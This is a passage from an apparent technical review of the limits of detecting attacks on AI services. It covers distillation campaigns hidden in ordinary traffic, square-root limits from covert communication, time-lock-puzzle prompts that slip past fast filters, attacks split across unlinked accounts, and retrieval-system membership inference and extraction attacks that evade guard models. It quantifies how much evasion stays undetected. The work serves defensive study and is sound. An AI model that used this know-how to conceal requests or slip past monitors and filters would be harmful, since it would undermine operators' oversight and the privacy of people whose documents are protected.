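When *D* is zero, waiting longer does not help. Khilar proves a bound for a related case, in which honest users sometimes do exactly what the attacker does. Khilar calls this "law matching", because probability theorists call a distribution a "law".

Suppose a distillation campaign runs through a group of accounts, and a monitor decides each week whether the traffic contains a campaign. In one benign week out of five, a class of students sends queries with the same joint distribution as the campaign's, independently of other traffic. A week with the campaign looks exactly like a benign week with the students. If the monitor catches the campaign half the time, it also raises a false alarm in half of the students' weeks, so it raises false alarms in at least 10% of all benign weeks. An operator who tolerates false alarms in only 1% of benign weeks can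 catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

In general, if the look-alike group appears with probability π and the false-alarm rate is at most α, then

power ≤ α / π,

where power is the statistician's word for the TPR, here the share of campaign weeks that the monitor flags. Rare look-alikes do no harm. If the students appear in one week out of 200, α/π is 2, and the bound rules nothing out.

It is enough that some honest group behaves like the campaign often enough, even if that group differs from the average user. This makes relays a difficult case, because a relay forwards its own customers' requests to the model and keeps the answers, so real people with real purposes wrote every query. Khilar calls the match an assumption, because a relay that sends many customers' sessions through one account, or forwards only the valuable requests, may differ from ordinary users.

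Honest groups make a campaign harder to detect even when they don't match it exactly. A monitor that looks for unusually coordinated accounts will also find classes with the same homework and companies running the same script. If ordinary traffic contains ten such groups a week and the operator accepts an α of 1%, the campaign has to look more suspicious than all but about one in 1,000 such groups to be flagged. Khilar treats this calculation as only a rough guide, because it assumes the groups are independent and one of the scores tested on real traffic did not behave as it predicts.

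The bound on power holds only if the campaign and its look-alikes match in all the data available to the monitor. Payment records or network addresses could distinguish them even if their queries don't. Operators can also intervene in the traffic. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, comparing the slowed periods with the others is valid however ordinary traffic behaves, but an honest team with backup accounts would react the same way as a campaign.

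### Hidden messages and the square-root law

Khilar's argument about look-alikes comes from steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, first treated the subject in terms of computational difficulty. They imagine a prisoner, Alice, who sends innocent-looking messages to Bob past a warden, who must tell whether they contain anything secret. Alice's scheme is secure if no efficient warden can distinguish her messages from innocent ones appreciably better than by guessing. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already assumes that such functions exist.

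In a later version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that one-way functions are also necessary, and so is the ability to sample from the channel, meaning to draw examples of the innocent messages the warden expects. Similarly, someone attacking an AI service needs a supply of ordinary queries to imitate ordinary traffic exactly, which a relay has and most other attackers lack. Unlike Alice, whose cover messages can be about anything, the attacker also has to send queries that produce useful answers.

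In the radio transmissions that Bash and colleagues studied, the imitation is slightly off. Alice sends a faint signal that the warden might mistake for noise. At low power, the relative entropy per channel use grows with the square of the power, so halving the power cuts the evidence to a quarter. Over *n* uses, Alice can keep the total evidence constant by making her power proportional to 1/√*n*. The information she can send then grows only in proportion to √*n*. If she tries to send more, either the warden detects her or Bob cannot reliably decode the message.

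Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found the same square-root growth for a broad class of channels, provided that what the warden sees when Alice is silent is not a mixture of what her signals produce. If it is such a mixture, she can send those signals in the right proportions and reproduce silence exactly, so evidence never builds up, as in law matching.

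To apply the square-root law to queries, Khilar supposes that a share *p* of ordinary queries would be useful to the attacker, who wants a larger share *c*. The least detectable way to get it is to use queries that real users send, in their usual proportions within the useful part and within the rest, and to change only how often the useful part comes up. The relative entropy per query is then

*d*(*c*‖*p*) = *c* ln(*c*/*p*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*)),

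which is close to (*c* − *p*)² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) when *c* is only slightly above *p*. Over *n* queries, the attacker gains *m* = *n*(*c* − *p*) extra useful ones, and the total relative entropy is about *m*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)*n*). Keeping that total below the alarm level of ln(1/α) requires

*m* ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α)).

Khilar's worked example uses a *p* of 1.48%, measured in WildChat for a campaign aimed at mathematics. The attacker sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, so *n* is 19,680, and α is 1%. Ordinary users sending that many queries would include about 291 useful ones. The formula allows the attacker about 51 more, which raises the useful share from 1.48% to 1.74%. Longer campaigns gain slowly:

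| Weeks | Queries | Useful queries in ordinary traffic | Extra useful queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,920 | 73 | 26 |
| 12 | 19,680 | 291 | 51 |
| 48 | 78,720 | 1,165 | 103 |

Sixteen times as many queries bring only four times as many extra useful ones. This is encouraging for an operator worried about copying, because it limits what an attacker can take without leaving evidence. But the limit does not sharply separate attackers who are caught from those who are not. An attacker who takes exactly 51 extra queries would, on average, trip the ideal monitor at about the end of the twelve weeks.

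Unlike the ideal monitor, a real one usually cannot identify which accounts to watch. Khilar therefore derives a second limit for a monitor that can classify every account by its type of user but cannot tell which accounts are colluding. The attacker then sets up accounts that pose as honest users interested in the subject, so the monitor can detect the campaign only from the number of such accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, of which 250 (0.25%) normally focus on the subject, about 14 of the attacker's accounts could escape detection over twelve weeks. Each could send as many useful queries as an honest user with that interest.

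These limits are stricter when *p* is smaller. They assume that the attacker's useful queries are indistinguishable from those of honest users who ask about the same subject. If the attacker has to write new queries, and they differ from honest ones in wording or timing, the evidence grows faster than the formula allows for. Operators can capture these differences by recording more than the topic of each query.

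### Filters much faster than the model

The limits described so far apply even to detectors with unlimited computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a setting where hostile and ordinary prompts do differ, but a fast filter does not have time to find the difference.

The theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve, even with many processors. In the best-known kind, the maker multiplies two primes to get *n* and picks a starting number. The solver has to square that number *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. With *n* = 5 × 7 = 35, a starting number of 3 and ten squarings, the solver gets 9, then 11, then 16, and reaches 11 at the tenth step. The maker, who knows the primes, can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder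 after division by (5 − 1)(7 − 1) = 24, which is 16. Raising 3 to the 16th power takes only four squarings and gives the same answer. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large *t*, this shortcut saves the maker nearly all the work. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but decades of experience suggest that they have none.

The theorem starts with a language model *M* that takes about *t* steps to produce a token, and a generator *G* of ordinary prompts. The prompts must have high entropy, meaning that writing one involves many random choices. If time-lock puzzles of the kind above are secure, then there exist a modified model *M*′ and a generator *G*′ of adversarial prompts with these properties:

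1. When a prompt from *G*′ conceals a harmful request, *M*′ responds almost exactly as *M* would respond to the request in plain words.
2. On ordinary prompts from *G*, *M*′ almost always behaves exactly like *M*.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can distinguish the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G* appreciably better than by guessing.

The proof relies on the random bits that a language model uses to choose tokens. *G*′ replaces those bits with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, both processed to look random, so the resulting text reads like any other prompt from *G*. The modified model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request with the solution, and answers it. A filter can recover the bits too, but without the solution they look random. Any fast filter that could distinguish these prompts from ordinary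 ones would also provide a fast way to distinguish such puzzles from random numbers, which the proof assumes is impossible.

Unlike in the first bound, the total variation distance here is close to 1, because a detector with unlimited time could solve the puzzle and tell nearly every adversarial prompt from ordinary ones. A fast filter, however, can use almost none of that difference to tell them apart.

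The theorem proves that no filter that uses little compute can protect every model without looking inside it. The proof needs only one model that defeats such filters, and *M*′ is that model. The theorem doesn't show that the particular model an operator wants to protect can recover hidden bits from a prompt, or that it would solve a puzzle it found there. To a model that doesn't do both, the adversarial prompt is just an ordinary prompt. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

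The conference version, retitled *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small experiments in which encoding jailbreaks with simple ciphers usually helped them get past two public guard models. The experiments support the idea that a model can decode what a filter misses. They do not reproduce the theorem's more worrying feature, that hostile prompts can pass as ordinary traffic, because messages in cipher look nothing like ordinary ones.

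Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that filtered systems "can never be completely safe", which is broader than what the theorem proves. The theorem covers only filters that are very much faster than the model, and it gives no detection rate for any deployed filter. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would apply only to a filter that finished in far fewer than 1,000 steps. As stated, it does not cover a filter that always takes one-hundredth of the model's time. The conclusion in the 2026 version that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability therefore goes further than the proof.

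Defenders have several options. The first property concerns a model that would comply with the harmful request if it were stated plainly, so training the model to refuse such requests removes the danger even if the filter detects nothing. A probe inside the model could catch the request after the model has decrypted it, because the model has by then done the computation that the filter lacked the resources to do. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that protection needs access to the model's internals. Restricting the input also works. If a service only lets users choose from a menu of 16 requests, each choice carries at most four bits, far too few to hold a puzzle.

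Ball and colleagues show that rewriting every prompt before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the hidden bits, can also fail. A watermark is a hidden mark in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to get a concealed request past a filter limited to those edits.

Two other theorems in the 2025 version cover models built to help the attacker, using either a secret key shared with the attacker or a published key that anyone can use. Here, even filters slower than the model fail if they cannot break standard encryption. Such a model would have a deliberate backdoor, so the natural defence is to control who trains it and how.

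### Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose

Splitting a harmful task across accounts creates a problem that neither more computing power nor a better understanding of the text can solve. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a harmful task whose steps honest users also request. The attacker sends each step from a different account and combines the answers elsewhere. The operator may be able to link some accounts, but has no information about who eventually holds which answers.

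To make their result as strong as possible, Sun and colleagues assume an ideal defender that sees every past request and all the links the service can establish between accounts, has unlimited computing power, and can know exactly what capability each answer provides. The only things it doesn't know are future requests and who pools the answers.

Suppose three unlinked accounts request steps A, B and C of a harmful task. The accounts might all be controlled by one person, or they might belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. The requests, their order and the account details are the same in both cases, so any defender makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, the harmful task succeeds in the first case and nothing bad happens in the second. Sun and colleagues call this non-identification, meaning that the records do not determine whether an attack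 took place. In the terms used earlier, the total variation distance between the records in the two cases is zero.

Adding signals computed from the same records does not help. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to text embeddings, classifier scores, and the model's internal activations and draft answers. These signals may help a defender understand what a request is for in general, but the ideal defender already has that understanding.

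A defender who wants to be certain of stopping a task must block at least one request in every combination that could complete it. If the task needs steps A, B and C, and the records contain two requests for A, three for B and four for C, there are 24 combinations. Blocking both requests for A breaks all of them, but blocking any single request does not. The number of honest users blocked depends on how many of them want the least popular step.

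Sun and colleagues turn this into an exact trade-off for attackers who try each step only once. It uses five quantities:

- *c*ₕᵢ is the number of honest requests that ask for step *i* of harmful task *h*.
- *d*ₕ is the smallest *c*ₕᵢ for task *h*, which is the number of honest requests for its least popular step.
- *D* is the sum of *d*ₕ over all protected tasks. It is a count, unrelated to the relative entropy above.
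- *B* is the number of these honest requests that the defender expects to block during one attack campaign.
- ASR is the attack success rate, here for the task that the attacker is most likely to complete.

The lowest ASR that any defender can achieve is

ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

The formula assumes role exchangeability, which means that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the *c*ₕᵢ + 1 requests for a given step, whatever the defender has seen. Blocking the attacker's request with probability *r* therefore means blocking each honest one with probability *r* too, or *r* × *c*ₕᵢ honest requests on average. Blocking one step is enough to stop a task, so the defender can stop task *h* with probability *r* by blocking as few as *r* × *d*ₕ honest requests on average. Doing this for every task blocks *r* × *D*. With a budget of *B* blocked honest requests, the highest possible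 *r* is *B*/*D*, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *B*/*D*.

Suppose one protected task has three steps that attract 20, 50 and 10 honest requests, and another has two steps that attract 30 and 90. Then *D* is 10 + 30 = 40, out of 200 honest requests. If the defender may block 1% of the honest requests, *B* is 2 and the ASR is at least 95%. Reducing the ASR to zero means blocking 40 honest requests, or 20%.

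The defender can achieve the optimum by tossing a single weighted coin for the whole campaign. Depending on the result, the defender either blocks every request for the least popular step of each task or allows everything. Tossing a separate coin for each task would leave each task's chance of success unchanged but make it more likely that at least one succeeds.

The formula also assumes that the attacker has no other way to get the answers and that no two tasks share a step. Shared steps would favour the defender, since one refusal could then disrupt several tasks. A step that honest users never ask for would also favour the defender, who could refuse it without turning any of them away.

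Role exchangeability is the most promising assumption to break. If honest requests for a step come from familiar accounts and the attacker's comes from a new one, the defender can block new accounts and serve the rest. This rule can bring the ASR close to zero, and the share of honest requests it blocks shrinks as the familiar accounts send more. If honest users also arrive through new accounts that look like the attacker's, the original trade-off returns. The outcome depends on how honest users' requests are grouped into accounts, which an operator can influence by requiring stable accounts.

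### What changes when attackers can retry

An attacker who may try each step up to *R* times fails only if the defender blocks every attempt. Honest users retry as well, so the same policy now refuses them repeatedly. If β is the share of all honest requests that the defender blocks, including retries, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible ASR is

ASR = max(0, 1 − β / (*d* (*R* − (*R* − 1)β))).

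Here *d* corresponds to *D* but is expressed as a share. It is the share of honest users' original requests that concern a task's least popular step, summed over all tasks. In the example above, *d* is 40/200, or 0.2. The assumptions are the same as before, except that the attacker's requests must now remain indistinguishable from honest ones after every refusal.

| Attempts allowed | Lowest ASR if 1% of honest requests are blocked | Share of honest requests blocked to reach an ASR of zero |
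|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 56% |

Part of this deterioration comes from counting requests rather than people. An honest user who tries five times and never gets an answer counts as five blocked requests. If the operator instead counts people who are refused every time, and they make up a share *f* of honest users, the formula becomes 1 − *f*/*d*, which does not depend on *R*. If 1% of honest users are refused every time, the ASR is still 95%. Retries would therefore make a large difference here to an operator who cares about the number of refusals, but none to one who cares about lost customers.

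Retries do more damage where the defender started with an advantage, such as familiar honest accounts. Each refusal or answer tells the attacker something about what the defender lets through, and an adaptive attacker can use it to find the approach most likely to succeed. Let *r*ᵢ be the probability that the defender allows step *i* under that approach. If attempts are independent, the attacker completes the whole task with probability

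Π (1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)^*R*), multiplied over all the steps.

For three steps with an *r*ᵢ of 0.5 each, the probability is 12.5% with one attempt per step, 91% with five and 99.7% with ten. It approaches 1 as *R* grows, unless the defender always blocks at least one step, whatever approach the attacker tries. The defender cannot learn from refusals in the same way, because it cannot tell from the records whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest user.

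The assumption to challenge here is independence, which means that the service treats each attempt as if the earlier ones had never happened. This is realistic only if the attacker can keep returning unrecognized. Sun and colleagues list payment, reputation, rate limits and reliable links between accounts as possible remedies. Each makes a new identity harder to get or ties it to an old one, with some loss of access and privacy for honest users. An operator can also restrict how the answers are used, for example by letting a program run only inside the service, so that the attacker cannot export it and combine it with the others.

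## Queries that probe a hidden document collection, and how often filters flag them

The theorems limit what any detector can do, but they don't give detection rates for commercial filters. The most direct measurements for benign-looking queries come from attacks on RAG systems. Some attackers openly ask for the hidden text, while others use normal questions to extract the same information, and researchers have tested both kinds of query on the same filters.

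### Why someone would want to know what is in a collection

In membership inference, the attacker usually has a copy of the document and wants to know whether the operator has it too. Suppose somebody has a letter about a named patient's sore knee and works out that it is in the collection behind a psychiatric clinic's chatbot. The letter itself reveals little, but its presence there suggests that the clinic is treating the patient.

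Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list health records, addresses, internal manuals, proprietary research and compliance guidelines as examples of such documents. Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, add that even a yes or no about an internal policy or business record can expose a company's plans. Membership inference also has legitimate uses. For example, a publisher could send the same queries as an attacker to check whether a company has put the publisher's books into a collection without a licence.

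The simplest way to probe a hidden document collection is to ask the system whether it contains a certain text. Guan and colleagues point out that the purpose of such questions is obvious, so systems tend to refuse or detect them. Other attackers try to make the system reproduce its documents, which reveals both which documents are in the collection and what they say.

A less conspicuous method is to ask about facts in the document. A system that has the document should answer more of these questions correctly than one that does not. Naseh and colleagues' Interrogation Attack asks 30 such questions about each document and computes a score from the answers.

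The attack worked well in tests on three collections of scientific and medical texts with four language models. For each collection, the tests used 1,000 documents that were in it and 1,000 that were not. The AUROC, here the chance that a document in the collection scored above one outside it, ranged from 0.93 to 0.995. With the threshold set so that 1% of outside documents were wrongly identified as members, the attack found 26% to 91% of the real members. It did worse when the collection held a similar document or when the language model could answer the questions without the document. Very short or generic documents are also harder to detect because they contain too few distinctive facts to ask about.

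### Seven attacks and two detectors

Naseh and colleagues then measured how often filters flag the Interrogation Attack and six earlier attacks. For each attack, they ran 500 prompts, 125 from each of four datasets, through two detectors. The first was Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for prompt injections and jailbreaks in general. The second was a few-shot judge. They showed the language model GPT-4o four worked examples and instructed it to label each query "natural" or "context-probing".

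For comparison, they ran ordinary questions from two public datasets. SQuAD consists of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and AI Medical Chatbot contains patients' questions to doctors.

| Attack | What the query does | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context repetition | Asks for all retrieved text | 92.8% | 13.4% |
| Prompt-injected extraction | Asks for an exact copy of hidden text | 100% | 58.4% |
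| Role-play extraction | Uses a jailbreak to request all documents | 99.8% | 100% |
| RAG-MIA | Asks whether a text is in the context | 100% | 16.0% |
| S²-MIA | Supplies part of a document and asks for matching text | 62.6% | 7.0% |
| MBA | Asks for words removed from a document | 92.8% | 97.4% |
| Interrogation Attack | Asks about facts in a document | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary questions | | 0.2% | 0% (SQuAD), 12.6% (medical) |

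Naseh and colleagues report one figure for the judge on ordinary questions and two for Lakera, but do not say which dataset each figure is for. Lakera's figures are assigned above in the order the paper lists the datasets.

The judge flagged at least 92.8% of the prompts in five of the six earlier attacks and 62.6% in the other, but only six of the 500 natural questions. Lakera was less consistent. It flagged nearly all the prompts from two attacks but only 13.4% of the explicit requests to repeat all retrieved text, barely more than the 12.6% of patients' questions it flagged. So a blunt request can also get past a filter, particularly one designed for other attacks.

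The paper claims that detectors flag earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as the Interrogation Attack. Only the judge's results can produce a ratio that large. The rounded rates in the table give 77 for the attacks it flagged at 92.8% and 83 for those it flagged at 100%. Lakera's largest ratio is 20, and its ratio for S²-MIA is only 1.4. The judge's high ratios are also fragile because it flagged only six Interrogation Attack prompts. If it had flagged three more, the ratio of 83 would have dropped to 56.

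The judge outputs a label with no score, and Naseh and colleagues tested Lakera at a single operating point, so neither detector has a full ROC curve. The table cannot show whether a different threshold would have caught more of the natural questions at a tolerable FPR.

### Steering and command

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides an extraction query into two parts, a distinction that can help explain the judge's results. The "information" steers the search component towards certain documents, and the "command" tells the language model to reproduce whatever the search has found.

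Every query to a RAG system, honest or hostile, contains text that steers the system toward relevant documents. Few users need to tell the system to print everything it has retrieved, so a command to do so is much better evidence of an attack than the steering text. A filter that flags such commands can catch many attacks without working out which documents the attacker wants.

The judge's instructions closely fit this explanation. They define natural queries as those that suit the system's purpose, such as requests for facts or summaries, and context-probing queries as attempts to reach hidden inputs, metadata or details of the system's behaviour. One of the four examples labelled "natural" is a request for a summary of a patient's record. By this definition, a question about a fact in a document is natural whoever sends it. The judge labelled most of the 500 probes correctly under its instructions,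 which did not include detecting the purpose behind a series of questions.

RAG-MIA and the Interrogation Attack both try to find out whether a document is in the collection, and both can use yes-or-no questions. RAG-MIA's questions are about the system's context, while the Interrogation Attack's are about the document's subject. The judge flagged 100% of RAG-MIA's prompts and 1.2% of the Interrogation Attack's. The attacks also differ in how much of the document they quote, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of question alone.

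Qi and colleagues come closer to isolating the command's effect. They tested six extraction attacks on four collections: medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions. Five attacks used the same command with different steering text, from random tokens to fluent sentences related to the collection. The sixth, IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack), asked benign-looking questions without a command.

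One of the defences, the query block, used a language model to check whether each query was malicious before the system ran a search. The model received no examples of attacks. The query block stopped most queries from the five attacks that included a command but was ineffective against IKEA.

IKEA and CopyBreak both produce fluent queries, and the documents retrieved for them typically have a similarity to the query of about 0.4, against about 0.2 for two attacks that use software to optimise their steering text. IKEA got past the query block, but CopyBreak, one of the five attacks with a command, did not. Fluency and relevance were therefore not enough to pass, which suggests that the block was reacting mainly to the command.

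Without the command, the language model tends to paraphrase or summarise the retrieved documents. On a collection of Vietnamese medical questions and answers, Qi and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between the answers and the retrieved documents. Two attacks with a command scored 99 and 100 out of 100, while IKEA scored 2. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this gap, because it compares each of IKEA's answers with all the retrieved documents joined together, but the other attacks' answers with one document at a time. Still, someone who wants the exact text of a contract or a novel gets much less from benign questions than someone who only wants the facts.

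### Extracting a collection through benign questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IKEA, an attack designed to extract as much as possible from a collection the attacker has never seen. The Interrogation Attack, by contrast, checks for one known document. In IKEA, the attacker asks questions about the collection's subject and uses the answers to choose later questions.

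Wang and colleagues ran IKEA and three earlier attacks for 256 queries each on five collections. Their input defence combined a check of each query's intention, a keyword filter and an instruction telling the model to ignore malicious requests. The table shows the share of queries that received a useful answer, for one combination of language model and search component.

| Collection | IKEA, no defence | IKEA, with defence | Earlier attacks, no defence | Earlier attacks, with defence |
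|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 92% | 92% | 48–99% | 0% |
| Harry Potter | 78% | 77% | 33–100% | 0% |
| Pokémon | 69% | 59% | 29–98% | 0% |
| General knowledge | 89% | 86% | 35–96% | 0% |
| Legal contracts | 94% | 93% | 23–98% | 0% |

A query can fail because the defence blocks it or because the collection has no answer to it, so these percentages are not detection rates. The lack of answers explains why IKEA often failed on the Pokémon collection even without a defence. The change between the columns shows the defence's effect more clearly. The defence stopped all three earlier attacks completely but reduced IKEA's share of useful answers by at most ten percentage points.

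A separate output filter blocked answers that overlapped too much with a retrieved document. It hardly affected IKEA, whose answers were mostly paraphrases, and it did not reliably stop verbatim copying. One attack that demanded whole documents got useful answers to at most 5% of its queries on four collections, but to 91% on the legal contracts.

Wang and colleagues also built two detectors with IKEA in mind. One reads a sequence of queries and learned from examples of three attacks, including IKEA, and from real people's conversations with RAG systems. The other looks for shifts in meaning and is based on ControlNET, a firewall for RAG systems. Both detected two of the earlier attacks almost perfectly, but their results on IKEA were poor:

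| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of queries | 0.76 | 3% | 24% |
| Shifts in meaning | 0.75 | 0% | 11% |

Both detectors detect a real difference between IKEA and benign use, but this helps little at a low false positive rate. Even at a rate of 10%, the detector for shifts in meaning barely beats random flagging, which would catch 10%.

The people who designed the attack produced these results, and a team working on defence might have built better detectors. But the query block that Qi and colleagues tested independently also failed against IKEA, so there is good evidence that a filter looking for malicious intent in single queries will miss this type of attack.

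The two teams disagree about how much IKEA collects. Both counted distinct documents as a share of all the documents an attack retrieved. On the medical conversations, Wang and colleagues measured 87% for IKEA and 41% for DGEA, an attack that optimises its steering text and adds a command. Qi and colleagues found 24.5% for IKEA and 60.9% for DGEA, averaged over four collections. Different search settings and collections may explain some of the gap, but the reversal makes it hard to accept the claim that benign questions are the more efficient way to copy a collection.

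The extracted material can still be useful. In one test, Wang and colleagues built a substitute system from what IKEA had extracted from the medical conversations and used it to diagnose conditions from symptoms. It named the right condition in 38% of cases, compared with 41% for a system with the original collection.

Some of what the IKEA attack appears to extract is knowledge the language model already had. When Wang and colleagues disconnected the medical collection and sent the same questions, the answers scored 0.58 for similarity in meaning to the documents, compared with 0.71 when the collection was connected. The increase of 0.13 is a better measure of what came from the collection than the full 0.71. On news articles published after the model's training had ended, the attack still got useful answers to 78% of its queries. It therefore does obtain new information, but a high similarity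 score on old, widely copied text overstates how much.

### The cost of stricter filters

An operator could respond by making the filters stricter, and the effect on honest users would depend on what the filters look for. A stricter rule against commands would affect people who need exact wording, such as a lawyer asking for the text of a clause or a nurse asking for dosage instructions. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often their filters for malicious intent refuse such requests. Lakera flagged 12.6% of patients' questions, which suggests that the problem can be serious even without stricter settings, since an operator with that rate would turn away one question in eight. Naseh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither of their detectors significantly affects natural queries.

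A rule against suspicious steering is even harder to write, because honest users steer the search too. Qi and colleagues tested a defence that discards any document whose similarity to the query falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 sharply reduced the reach of attacks that used random or optimised text, but had less effect on IKEA and CopyBreak. At 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing, but genuine users also lost much of the relevant material, because their questions have similar scores to the benign-looking attacks.

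Wang and colleagues found an even worse trade-off when they replaced some of the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. On the Pokémon collection, a replacement ratio of 10% cut the share of distinct documents that IKEA reached from 56% to 13%, but it also cut the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to zero. A gentler method adds random noise to the rule that decides which documents are similar enough to retrieve. In separate tests on the medical conversations, it reduced IKEA's reach from 93% to 55%. The system also retrieved 21% fewer documents on average, which may have worsened its answers to honest questions.

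Other defences change what the model can reveal, so the operator does not need to identify attackers. An instruction to summarise the retrieved documents cut the overlap in wording from 100 to about 4 for one of the attacks on the Vietnamese collection. Qi and colleagues also tested SAGE, which rewrites the whole collection in advance so that the system has no original text to repeat. Of the defences they compared, SAGE was the most effective at limiting what the model reproduces, but they estimate that rewriting a collection of 517,000 company emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Both methods protect wording better than facts. SAGE deliberately preserves the documents' meaning, so a factual question should still get the right answer.

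Many RAG systems also paraphrase each query before searching, mainly to correct mistakes and resolve ambiguities. In a test with one language model and one document collection, Naseh and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the AUROC of MBA, the attack that asks for missing words, from 0.99 to 0.85. The AUROC of the Interrogation Attack fell only from 0.972 to 0.966, because its questions are still about the same facts after paraphrasing.

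Naseh and colleagues see two direct ways to make their attack fail. The system could answer questions about its own documents incorrectly, which would defeat its purpose, or it could answer questions about missing documents as well as if it had them, which would make the collection unnecessary. Their reasoning applies to a system that must answer everyone equally well. An operator who checks who is asking can still give full answers to some people and withhold them from others.

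### Are the probes "virtually indistinguishable"?

Naseh and colleagues found that two detectors built for other purposes rarely flagged their attack's queries. This result is too narrow to support their description of the attack as "virtually indistinguishable from natural queries".

The judge flagged 1.2% of the probes and 0.2% of ordinary questions. The first rate is six flags among 500 probes, and the second is only one flag if there were also 500 ordinary questions. Six flags in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%. If the true rates for probes and ordinary questions were equal, seven flags would split at least as unevenly as six to one about one time in eight. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the judge can distinguish probes from ordinary questions. If the measured rates were exact, the total variation distance between the two distributions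 of prompts would be at least 0.01.

Lakera flagged 5% of the probes, none of the SQuAD questions and 12.6% of the patients' questions. A flag would therefore be good evidence of a probe in a service whose users ask questions like SQuAD's, but in a medical service it would make a probe slightly less likely, because genuine patients trigger the filter more often than probes do.

Neither dataset shows how people normally query the collections under attack. Paid workers wrote the SQuAD questions for a reading test, and patients describing their own symptoms write differently from people looking for a scientific paper. A fair test of whether the probes can pass as ordinary traffic would compare them with real users' questions to the same system, using a detector trained to tell the two apart.

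Such a detector would have more evidence than the judge had. The 30 probes for one document all concern that document and request the same short form of answer. Few ordinary users would send such a uniform series, although a student preparing for an exam might. Choi, Park and colleagues use a related clue in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*: a membership probe is typically very similar to just one document in the collection.

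### Thirty queries instead of one

An attacker who needs 30 answers gives the filter 30 chances to flag something. If each query has a probability *q* of being flagged and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰.

For the judge, this is 1 − 0.988³⁰, or about 30%, for the probes and 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6%, for 30 ordinary questions. The results for both detectors are:

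| Queries | Judge, one query | Judge, 30 queries | Lakera, one query | Lakera, 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 1.2% | 30% | 5.0% | 79% |
| SQuAD questions | 0.2% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medical questions | 0.2% | 6% | 12.6% | 98% |

For the judge, the gap in flag rates between probes and ordinary questions grows from one percentage point to about 25, which helps the operator. For Lakera, the same calculation gives a worse result for a medical service, where 98% of patients who asked 30 questions would trigger at least one flag.

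The 30% figure is very uncertain. The judge's true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%, which puts the chance of at least one flag over 30 queries between about 12% and 55%. The flags are also unlikely to be independent, because all 30 questions concern the same document. If the document's subject causes the flags, the judge may flag many of the questions about one document and none about another. In the extreme case where it flags either all 30 or none, the chance of at least one flag is 1.2%, the same as for a single query. Naseh and colleagues report only the overall rate for each attack, which does not show how the flags cluster.

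A single flag would also be poor grounds for blocking anyone. If one in 1,000 series of 30 queries is an attack and flags are independent, then among 100,000 series the judge would flag at least one query in about 30 of the 100 attacks and about 5,800 of the 99,900 innocent series. Only about one in 200 flagged series would be an attack. Requiring two flags would reduce the false alarms to about 170 but catch only five of the attacks.

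An attacker who checks many documents is easier for an operator to spot. Testing 100 documents takes 3,000 queries, on which the judge would raise about 36 flags, compared with about six for 3,000 ordinary questions. That difference is large enough to justify a closer look at the account, if the measured rates hold for the operator's own traffic and all 3,000 queries can be traced to the same attacker.

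## Detectors that look beyond the wording of a query

The judge that passed nearly all of the natural questions checked only their wording, but an operator has other evidence. Mirabel uses the scores that the search component computes for how closely a query matches each document. CanaryRAG checks the answer, which shows what the model did with the documents it received. AdvGuard compares a user's logged queries with one another.

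### Queries too close to one document

A RAG system usually turns the query and every document into vectors and ranks the documents by cosine similarity to the query. Mirabel, which Choi and colleagues published in May 2025, reuses these scores to find queries whose closest document scores well above the rest. A membership probe, which tests whether a particular document is in the collection, usually produces this pattern if the document is there.

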